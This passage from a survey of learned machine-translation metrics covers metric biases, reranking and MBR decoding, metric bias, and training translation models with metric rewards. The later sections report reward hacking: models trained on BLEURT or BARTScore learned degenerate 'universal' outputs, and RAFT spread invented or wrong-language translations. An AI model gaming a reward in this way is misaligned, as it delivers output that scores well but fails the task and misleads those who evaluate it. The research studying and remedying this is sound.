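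LLM judges don't necessarily find the same errors as people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared the errors marked by four LLMs with those marked by human annotators at WMT in 2025. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, the LLMs' overlap with people was 0.30 or 0.31, compared with 0.45 between people.

### What the ratings pass on

WMT's direct assessments cover nearly 50 language pairs, but its MQM scores cover only seven, according to Juraska and colleagues. For any other pair, a metric has to extrapolate. Two of the first COMET models show the risk. One was trained on edits and the other on support messages, neither had ratings for Gujarati or Kazakh, and both did slightly worse than BERTScore on those languages. The version trained on WMT's ratings did better than BERTScore on both, so the right kind of rating may matter as much as the right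 language.

Average human ratings differ widely between languages. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, report an average of 0.84 for English to German and 0.51 for English to Gujarati, because past systems were much worse at Gujarati. To test whether COMET picks up such differences, they retrained it after removing the best or worst quarter of the English-to-Chinese ratings. The same Chinese translations averaged 0.770 with the full data, 0.751 without the best quarter and 0.789 without the worst. A COMET score is therefore partly a prediction based on how earlier systems did in that language. This does little harm when comparing two systems in one language pair, but it means that scores for different languages can't be compared.

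A trained metric's scores can also depend on clues that have nothing to do with translation. In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues put the year of the contest in front of every translation in the training data, where average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. The resulting metric gave the same test set an average score of 0.737 when every translation was labelled 2019 and 0.749 when every translation was labelled 2021.

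A metric also depends on who rated its training data. Juraska and colleagues trained one model on direct assessments, mostly by non-experts, and another on MQM scores. On single English-to-German segments, the first agreed with professionals' MQM scores 50.4% of the time and the second 54.7%. Juraska and colleagues also left out the 2021 assessments of translations into English because the quality was too low.

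Ratings also become outdated as translation systems improve. Sellam and colleagues warned in 2020 that because of this "quality drift", a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

### A lean towards adequacy

WMT's yearly contest influences which metrics developers build and adopt, so any bias in the contest can spread to the metrics. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found that the contest rewards metrics that measure adequacy (whether the meaning comes across) more than those that measure fluency.

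Researchers split the MQM errors from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors, and ranked the systems on each. The two rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the data set. In those cases, the full MQM score matched the adequacy ranking 86% of the time.

A metric can rank systems correctly without measuring fluency if the systems differ much more in adequacy. Suppose three systems average 2, 4 and 6 points for adequacy errors and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 for fluency errors. Their totals are 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0, so ranking them by adequacy alone gets every pair right, while even a perfect measure of fluency would get every pair wrong. In the real data, adequacy scores varied about three times as much between systems as fluency scores did.

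Part of this difference reflects the annotators' judgement that errors in meaning are more serious, and Shayegh and colleagues saw no reason to correct that. The rest depends on which systems happened to be in the contest. To reduce that part, the researchers built artificial systems from the real translations. They sorted the translations of each segment from most to least adequate, gave the best translation of every segment to one artificial system, the next best to another, and so on. They did the same for fluency and tested 13 metrics on the combined set.

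| Metric | Sides with adequacy when the two conflict | Place on WMT's systems | Place on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi, largest version | 78% | 1 | 7 |
| MetricX, retrained on MQM only | 58% | 7 | 3 |
| Metric trained only on adequacy errors | 65% | 4 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 8 | 8 |
| BLEU | 71% | 11 | 10 |

COMETKiwi and the retrained MetricX rank in a different order depending on the set of systems used to compare them. Shayegh and colleagues conclude that metric development inherits the bias of the contest, and that translation systems developed with those metrics could inherit it too. The table shows the contest's effect on the rankings, but they did not trace the bias into new metrics or translation systems. The metric trained only on adequacy errors came first even on the balanced set, so that set didn't just reward attention to fluency. BLEU also favours adequacy,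 so replacing it with a learned metric doesn't introduce that preference. Favouring adequacy is probably right for a safety manual, but for a novel it could lead a developer to choose the less fluent system.

### Unfamiliar subjects

The 2022 contest tested trained metrics on everyday text such as news and social media. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested them on abstracts of biomedical papers, which are further from the usual training data. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 MQM annotations of translations by 21 systems in 11 language directions.

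Correlations from different data sets aren't directly comparable, so Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. For seven trained metrics, the average lead in Kendall's tau was 0.14 on WMT text but only 0.05 on biomedical text. Metrics that use a pretrained network without training on ratings showed no such drop, but two versions of GEMBA, based on an older OpenAI model, lost almost all of their lead.

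They also retrained COMET to find the cause of its weakness on biomedical text. Training the encoder on more biomedical text did not help, but 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's correlation on that text from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The weakness therefore came from the ratings. Adding biomedical ratings also lowered the correlation on WMT text from 0.334 to 0.297. Even before this retraining, COMET agreed with the annotators on biomedical text better than any other metric tested.

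*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) questioned the use of BLEU as the baseline for judging trained metrics on different subjects. BLEU does unusually well on biomedical text, perhaps because the wording is formulaic, so a smaller lead over BLEU there needn't mean that the trained metrics got worse. Earlier studies had also changed the systems and annotators along with the subject, so Schmidt and colleagues had the same annotators judge the same six systems on news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers at chemical and pharmaceutical plants. They collected 18,800 annotations of translations from English into German, Korean and Chinese, and tested quality estimation (QE) metrics.

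On single segments, the best metrics agreed with an annotator about as well as another annotator did, on every kind of text. But annotators are inconsistent, which limits how well a metric or another annotator can agree with them. Replacing one person's German rating with the average of four raised the metrics' agreement from 0.54 to 0.60 on news but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on the medical documents. On the plant logs, annotators agreed almost perfectly about which systems were better, at about 0.96 out of 1, while the metrics mostly reached between 0.78 and 0.87.

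Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful improvement, so the metrics tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the hope, mentioned in the first section, that the errors of several metrics partly cancel.

The trained metrics also underrated the plant logs, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations compared with people, possibly because they treated unfamiliar jargon as errors. xCOMET flagged 80% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong, but annotators had marked only 23% of the text it flagged. GEMBA, now running on GPT-4o, showed no consistent bias of this kind. The contrast with its poor biomedical results might come from the newer model, the different prompt or the different test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which texts the model had seen in training, which is partly why Schmidt and colleagues used a private data set.

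For German, trained metrics also ranked the open-source system X-ALMA above DeepL on the medical documents, although people clearly preferred DeepL. This reversal did not happen for Korean or Chinese.

Jokes are even further from the training data. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared ways of translating memes from Russian into English, some of which gave the translation model an analysis of the meme. Three QE metrics tended to score the more literal translations, made without the analysis, among the best and those made with it among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics may score literal translations higher because of the ratings they were trained on, since WMT's raters in 2020 also favored literal translations.

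### Blank lines and the wrong language

People rarely rate empty lines or translations into the wrong language, so a metric trained on their ratings has little chance to learn that these should score zero. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested both with the 2022 version of COMET, whose scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores for one commercial system's translations from English and for several useless replacements.

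| Output | Should be Russian | Should be Ukrainian | Should be Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentences in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

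A translation loses only 0.025 COMET points if it is in Russian instead of the requested Ukrainian. The likely cause is that COMET's encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, whatever the language, which also lets it recognise paraphrases. COMETKiwi has an even more basic problem, because it uses no reference translation and nothing else in its input indicates which language the output should be in.

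COMET scored an empty line above a real translation for 5 of 1,977 Chinese-to-English sentences, and COMETKiwi did so for 8 of 550 German-to-English sentences. The score of an empty line also varies with the source sentence, so part of the score depends on the source alone.

BLEU scores an empty line at zero and a translation in another script at almost zero. It typically errs by penalising good translations that are worded differently from the reference, whereas in these tests COMET gave credit to output that no reader could use. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET, checking the output language with a separate program, and setting the score of empty output to zero. MetricX-25 addresses the problem of output in the wrong language by including the names of the source and target languages in its input.

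BLEU's faults are also easier to find than a trained metric's. Anyone can work out from the formula that a mistranslation such as output A will outscore a correct paraphrase. No such calculation is practical for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers have to try out inputs, and they can test only for faults that occur to them.

The scores can also be hard to reproduce. With an outdated version of the COMET software, one system's Chinese translations scored 0.911 instead of 0.862. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers and found that at least 50 reported COMET scores without specifying which COMET model they had used. The researchers released sacreCOMET, a program to record such details, as SacreBLEU had done for BLEU six years earlier.

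## Picking translations by metric score

A developer can also optimise a metric without changing the translation model. The model produces many candidate translations of each sentence, a metric scores them, and the system outputs the one with the best score. MERT searches for good weights once, on a tuning set, but this method searches the candidates for every sentence the system translates. BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, so the approach became much more attractive once learned metrics existed.

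### Scoring candidates without a reference

New text has no reference translation, so QE reranking uses a quality estimation metric $f$. From a set $C$ of candidates for the source $\mathbf{x}$, the system outputs

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}\in C} f(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric that needs a reference, and lets the other candidates stand in for it. Ideally, the system would output the candidate that scores best on average against all the translations a person might write. Nobody knows how probable each of those is, so MBR decoding uses the model's own probabilities and estimates the average from samples:

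$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{y}'\sim P(\cdot\mid\mathbf{x})}\big[u(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{y}')\big]\;\approx\;\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}\in C}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{y}_j)$$

The utility $u(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{y}')$ is the metric's score for $\mathbf{y}$ with $\mathbf{y}'$ as the reference. The $N$ samples $\mathbf{y}_j$ are usually also the candidates. "Risk" is the expected loss, so the candidate with the highest expected utility also has the lowest risk.

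Suppose a model has produced candidates A, B and D from the earlier examples, and the utility is GLEU, Google's sentence-level score based on shared sequences of one to four words.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *the committee postponed the strike until next week because of the vote* | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B: *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week* | 0.31 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
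| D: *the committee postponed the vote until next week owing to the strike* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 |

MBR decoding outputs D, which is correct. Scored against the human reference, the mistranslation A would have had the higher GLEU, 0.76 to 0.69. Here A loses because B and D share two phrases that it lacks, *the vote until next week* and *owing to the strike*.

This protection works only if the model is right more often than wrong. If it had drawn A twice, A would average 0.70 and D 0.65, and the system would output the mistranslation.

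MBR decoding also takes more computation than QE reranking, because it compares every candidate with every other instead of scoring each one once. With a thousand candidates, QE reranking requires a thousand scores and MBR decoding requires about a million comparisons.

### From word error rate to BLEURT

MBR decoding came to translation from speech recognition. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, described it as choosing a consensus translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. They also showed that the ordinary method, which outputs the most probable translation, is the special case where every wrong translation is treated as equally bad.

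They applied the method to lists of 1,000 candidates from a Chinese-to-English system. Using BLEU as the utility raised BLEU from 31.2 to 31.5, and using word error rate lowered word error rate from 64.9 to 64.3. Each version usually did best on the metric used to pick its output, as in the tuning experiments of the same decade. However, the method was hard to combine with MERT. Venugopal, Zollmann and Waibel (2005), in *Training and Evaluating Error Minimization Rules for Statistical Machine Translation*, pointed out that MERT requires each candidate's score to change linearly with the weight. In MBR decoding, a candidate's score depends on the probabilities of all the others, so the relationship is no longer linear. Their substitute, which samples sets of weights, took hours, while MERT took minutes.

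Neural systems gave researchers a new reason to look beyond the most probable translation. Beam search looks for high-probability outputs, but searching more thoroughly makes translations worse, and the most probable output is often an empty line. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives a milder example. A German text said that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", meaning people could see it coming. Beam search produced *The outbreak came "with announcement"*, and a human translator wrote *The outbreak occurred "predictably"*. The log-probabilities were −2.8 and −18.1, so the model gave the literal version a probability millions of times as high.

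MBR decoding inherits biases from the metric it uses as its utility function. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that its output still favoured certain lengths and overused common words because the metrics they used had the same biases.

### Lower BLEU and fewer errors

Freitag and colleagues, at Google, were the first to use a neural metric as the utility. Their model drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence, and professional translators marked errors in the chosen ones by the MQM method. These are the results for English to German, with BLEURT scores from the newer of two versions:

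| Output | BLEU | BLEURT | Log-probability | MQM points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with older BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

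Picking translations with the newer BLEURT lowered BLEU by nearly nine points, but the translators gave the output 18% fewer error points than the beam search output. Major errors of inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98. For German to English, the improvement was smaller, from 0.35 to 0.27 points, and not statistically significant.

The last two rows show the limits of the new metric. Picking translations by BLEURT raised their BLEURT score above that of the human translation, although the translators found more than four times as many error points in the picked translations as in the human one.

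In follow-up tests, Freitag and colleagues asked professionals to rate translations from 0 to 6. They tried a model with a quarter as many parameters and QE reranking with two reference-free versions of COMET. The table shows each result before and after picking, where "before" means beam search with the same model.

| Model and method | Score on the metric that picked | Professional rating |
|---|---|---|
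| Large model, MBR with BLEURT | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| Small model, MBR with BLEURT | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
| Large model, QE reranking (COMET-QE 2020) | 36.0 → 60.6 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| Large model, QE reranking (COMET-QE 2021) | 10.9 → 12.8 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

The score rose in all four cases, but the translations improved in only one. The small model produced too many poor candidates, which served both as the translations to choose from and as the stand-in references. QE reranking chose some translations that were unrelated to the source. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains some unrelated text, and the system outputs it if the metric mistakenly scores it highest. MBR decoding would choose an unrelated sentence only if it also resembled the other candidates.

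### Better candidates

QE reranking works better when the candidates are better. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 150 combinations of candidates, metrics and picking methods on each of four data sets. When the model sampled its candidates without restriction, most combinations did worse than beam search. Nucleus sampling did much better. It draws each word from only the most probable ones, using just enough of them to reach a total probability of 0.6. This restriction removes most of the garbled candidates before a metric scores them, so the bad results of QE reranking at Google may have come as much from the candidates as from the metrics.

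Fernandes and colleagues also combined the two methods to reduce computation. They scored every candidate with four QE metrics and the model's own probability, used MERT to weight the five scores, and then applied MBR decoding to only the best candidates. Narrowing 200 candidates to 50 would cut the comparisons from 40,000 to 2,500. Freitag and colleagues found that comparing 1,000 candidates with only five random samples kept much of the gain in BLEURT.

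With the larger models, BLEU fell as the number of candidates grew, while COMET rose. Human raters usually preferred the translations picked by metric to beam search output, but their favorite system was not always the one that scored best on the learned metrics. Picking by metric therefore helped overall, but the metrics were less reliable for choosing among picking methods.

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) reports that the method also brings gains on whole documents, with several QE metrics and translation models. The paper leaves out MBR decoding because of the computation it requires, and because earlier studies had not established that it gives better translations than QE reranking.

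### Wrong years and misspelt presidents

A procedure that searches for high scores will also find bad translations that a metric overrates. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used such a procedure to look for these translations in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Translating between English and German, they drew 100 candidates for each sentence, used COMET to pick one, and read the results. One chosen translation changed the year a musician left a band from 1970 to 1980. Another changed the name of Algeria's President Tebboune to Tebboene. Most of the other candidates had the right numbers and names, but this consensus did not prevent the mistakes.

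About 4.5% of numbers were wrong in the translations picked with BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF). The error rate was 7.2% with the COMET model trained on direct assessments and 16.6% with the one trained on MQM scores.

To see why, they made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. These are the average losses for German to English, with the 100 samples as references:

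| Change | In a number | In a name | In an ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character replaced | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Whole item replaced | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |

A wrong digit lowered the metric score less than a tenth as much as a one-letter misspelling of a noun. The drops were larger when Amrhein and Sennrich used human references, but the imbalance remained, so MBR decoding had revealed the fault without causing it.

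In 2021, WMT's metrics contest tested COMET on swapped numbers, and COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. The test compared a correct translation with a copy that differed only in the number, so even a tiny penalty for the wrong number was enough to rank the two correctly. Real candidate translations differ in many ways at once, and a slightly better phrase can outweigh a wrong year. A metric can therefore pass a test for a particular error and still let that error through when it is used to pick translations.

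Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it. They altered numbers and names in 61,000 translations, lowered their ratings, and added them to the 640,000 original examples. The next table shows how well numbers in the output matched the source and how well people's names matched the reference. A perfect match scores 100, though a second human translation scored only 74 to 78 on names.

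| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Retraining reduced mismatches in every column, but the output still had more of them than beam search output did. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that COMET's encoder gives similar vectors to different numbers and to different rare names, and that later training can't easily undo this. They studied one metric and one language pair, with a translation model that was not among the best of its time, so the error rates may differ for other metrics, languages and models.

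Newer metrics can also give bad translations high scores. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) scored faulty translations of an English sentence about gymnastics, which was supposed to be translated into Chinese. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. MetricX, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best, gave −2.05 to a Chinese translation that added a clause saying athletes no longer had to worry about safety. If a translation model produces such output even occasionally, a system that uses these metrics to pick translations may choose it.

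### A metric that picks can no longer judge

When a metric is used to pick a system's output, a high score on that metric is poor evidence of quality. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call this problem metric bias. They generated 128 candidate translations of each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to pick among them. Compared with human ratings, a learned metric overrated the translations it was used to pick. It also overrated translations picked with other learned metrics, so evaluating with a second learned metric does not remove the bias.

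Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied the same problem under the name of metric interference. They used Tower-v2, a translation LLM with 7 billion parameters, and picked from 20 candidates per sentence. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word. These are the scores for English to Chinese:

| Method | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
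|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 1.40 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 1.29 |

Picking translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.2 points. A gap of that size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues considered that figure too optimistic for translations picked this way. BLEU fell by four points, BLEURT fell slightly, and COMETKiwi and MetricX improved. These scores alone don't show whether the translations got better. BLEU's fall might mean lower quality or only freer wording, as in Google's experiment, and the gains on COMETKiwi and MetricX might be real or reflect training data that these metrics share with COMET.

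The distortion is easier to see in single sentences. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with one of 70 billion, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they kept the small model and picked translations with COMET, the two metrics did so on about 63%, and on most of the rest COMET rose while chrF fell. Even when chrF didn't change, COMET tended to rise. Picking with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. They also found that in the 2024 WMT contest, translations picked with COMET scored higher on COMET than translations from other systems that human raters had scored equally.

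The same effect occurs with LLM judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 was used to pick Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

A metric can also influence a system less directly, by selecting its training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the scores of one of three QE metrics. On each of these metrics, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best. But on nearly all the metrics, including BLEU and chrF, models trained on selected data scored better than the one trained on random data. The bias in this case mainly makes it hard to tell which metric selects best.

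### Ensembles and corrected scores

One remedy is to pick translations using several metrics, since a translation that scores well because of one metric's faults may score badly on the others. The metrics use different scales, so a simple way to combine them is to rank the candidates on each metric and average the ranks. Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters judged translations picked with such ensembles to be better than those picked with a single metric.

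Ensembles have practical limits. With 128 candidates, each added metric that uses references requires another 16,384 comparisons per passage. The study of medical documents and plant logs also found that learned metrics share many of their mistakes. A developer who uses all the good metrics to pick translations has none left for the evaluation.

The second remedy corrects the score without changing the translations. Pombal and colleagues trained a program, MINTADJUST, to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using ordinary translations that had not been picked using COMET. If a picked translation has a COMET score of 90, but ordinary translations with the same chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores average 87 on COMET, the corrected score is 87.

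They tested this on the 2024 contest, where one entry, a version of Tower-v2, had used COMET for MBR decoding. The table shows how well each metric agreed with human judgments when comparing that entry with the others. The measure accounts for both which system is better and how certain the difference is. The last column covers only comparisons with strong LLMs such as GPT-4.

| Metric | All opponents | Strong opponents |
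|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, which had picked the output | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction gained nothing across all opponents and less than one percentage point against the strong ones. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other entries reached 0.866 across all opponents. But Pombal and colleagues found that version by trying many on the same contest data, so it might do less well on other data. The metrics used for the correction are also somewhat biased towards COMET's choices, which limits how much they can correct.

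The other rows count against the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric. MetricX did no better than COMET, even though it wasn't used to pick the translations. chrF, which works on a different principle, did much worse than either. It is less exposed to COMET's bias, but it was already a poor measure of quality for good translations.

Another possible check is to score the translations with an LLM judge that wasn't used to pick them. In the Chinese-to-English test by Pombal and colleagues, two such judges scored COMET's choices slightly higher than greedy decoding, with Prometheus 2 giving them 3.58 instead of 3.54. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise in COMET would suggest, and both judges may share some of COMET's biases.

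## Training translation models on learned metrics

Selecting translations by metric score requires the system to generate many candidates for every sentence it translates. Developers can avoid this by training the model on the metric, so that its first attempt already scores well. But training also makes a metric's faults more dangerous, because selection only chooses among candidates the model would produce anyway, while training makes high-scoring output more common, including output that the metric wrongly scores highly.

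Developers train translation models on learned metrics in three main ways. They can fine-tune a model on its own best-scoring translations, as if people had written them. They can use preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better-scoring translation in each pair. Or they can use a policy-gradient method, such as REINFORCE, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled translation according to its score.

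### BLEURT as the reward

In 2019 Wieting and colleagues replaced the BLEU reward with a measure of how close the output is in meaning to the reference, so a correct synonym could earn credit. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. For each sentence, their model produced ten candidates by beam search. Training then raised the model's score for the candidate with the best BLEURT result until it exceeded its score for the one with the worst by a set margin. They also trained copies of the same models on a sentence-level version of BLEU.

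| Source language (into English) | BLEU: before, BLEU-trained, BLEURT-trained | BLEURT: before, BLEU-trained, BLEURT-trained |
|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2, 31.0, 28.9 | 0.167, 0.164, 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.1, 34.5, 34.2 | 0.069, 0.071, 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.2, 35.1, 33.1 | 0.086, 0.094, 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.8, 28.9, 20.8 | 0.154, 0.174, 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores in all four languages and lowered BLEU scores in three, with a drop of eight points for Japanese. Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared the two models' translations of 50 sentences each from German, Russian and Japanese. For coverage (leaving nothing out), they preferred the BLEURT-trained model in 23% of cases and the original model in 17%. For adequacy the shares were 24% and 22%, and for fluency they were equal.

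Shu and colleagues concluded that BLEURT is worth using as a reward and BLEU is not. Their human ratings hardly support the contrast. Workers preferred the BLEU-trained model to the original for adequacy by 26% to 16%, a larger margin than the BLEURT-trained model had. With about 150 sentences, chance could explain any of these differences. The Japanese result is more informative, because workers saw little difference between the two models despite a drop of eight BLEU points, which would normally suggest much worse translations.

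### Universal translations

Shu and colleagues found no sign that their models had learned to exploit BLEURT with meaningless text. Yan and colleagues, in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found that models did learn to do this. They applied minimum risk training with six metrics to models that translated between English and German, Chinese or Finnish.

When Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had started translating unrelated sentences into the same German hotel review, which praised the hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a copy that differed in one capital letter for another 386. On BLEURT's scale of roughly 0 to 1, the review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine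 always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

BARTScore is a metric that rates text by how likely a language model is to generate it. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore learned to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

The hotel review probably appeared for two reasons. The translation model's training data contained many similar reviews, which made one easy to produce. BLEURT was also trained partly on artificial examples, which may have made it less likely to penalize such text. BARTScore scores repeated words highly because repetition is easy for a language model to predict.

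BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, so a reward that is safe for one target language can fail for another. Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English, which may explain why they saw no nonsense, although the two teams used different versions of BLEURT.

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German model. One mixed the BLEURT objective with ordinary training on the references, and other metrics stopped declining once ordinary training had about half the weight. The other added a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET, to the BLEURT reward. Both combinations removed the repeated outputs, and the one with COMET also raised scores on COMET and UniTE, another trained metric, by about 14.5%. A sentence that exploits BLEURT evidently doesn't exploit COMET. But nobody rated the repaired models' translations, and Yan and colleagues pointed out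 that their method can't reveal a fault that all the metrics share.

### Fine-tuning on the best-scoring output

Unlike BLEURT, a quality estimation (QE) metric doesn't need a reference for every training sentence, so it can be used with source text alone, which is available in far larger amounts. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three QE metrics as rewards for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion.

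RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains the translation model in a loop. The model generates eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, then trains on the one the metric scores highest for each sentence. The updated model then generates the next batch.

In most of the experiments, the reward rose throughout, but BLEURT, used as a check, either stopped rising and then fell, or fell from the start. This happened because the QE metric scored some wrong translations above correct ones. For example, it gave 2.84 to "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", the correct translation of a Chinese heading. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English.

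Such errors stayed rare for much of the training and then multiplied. To see how this can happen, suppose that 1% of outputs contain an error and that the metric always ranks those outputs first. At least one of eight candidates will contain the error about 8% of the time, so about 8% of the winners will contain it. If the model learned to make the error at that rate, the next round would raise it to 47% and the one after that to 99%. A real model changes more slowly with each round, but each increase in the error rate still leads to a further increase.

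RAFT+, a version by He and colleagues, adds two rules: it rejects any candidate whose length is out of proportion to the source, and any that a language detector assigns to the wrong language. These are average test scores with one of the QE metrics as the reward. The high-resource languages are Chinese and German, paired with English, and the low-resource pairs are English–Ukrainian and Czech–Ukrainian.

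| Model and languages | COMET: before, RAFT, RAFT+ | BLEURT: before, RAFT, RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, high-resource | 81.0, 82.8, 83.1 | 67.6, 69.7, 70.3 |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 74.3, 82.6, 82.6 | 58.6, 69.6, 69.5 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 76.5, 77.8, 78.2 | 61.2, 61.7, 63.1 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 71.2, 73.6, 79.3 | 59.4, 41.4, 65.9 |

In the last row, RAFT without the rules raised COMET by 2.4 points and lowered BLEURT by 18. Much of the output was in the wrong language, which COMET barely penalises, so a developer who checked only COMET would have recorded an improvement.

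Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with RAFT+. They judged the trained model's translations at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. He et al. did not collect human ratings for the low-resource languages, where RAFT+'s rules mattered most. The rules also don't catch invented content when the translation is fluent and of normal length.

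The training needed little data. In the low-resource setting, about 10,000 source sentences without translations improved Llama 2 more than up to 3 million extra sentence pairs from the web did, though the web pairs were probably of poor quality. Because the model trained only on its own translations, He et al. inferred that it could already translate better than it usually did, and that the metric helped bring out this ability.

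### Training on preferred and rejected translations

RAFT learns only from the winner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for chatbots, learns from a preferred output $\mathbf{y}_w$ and a rejected one $\mathbf{y}_l$ for the same input. It minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_w\mid\mathbf{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}_w\mid\mathbf{x})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_l\mid\mathbf{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}_l\mid\mathbf{x})}\right)$$

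where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. DPO needs no separate reward model during the updates. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) describes the reward model as "embedded" in the LLM.

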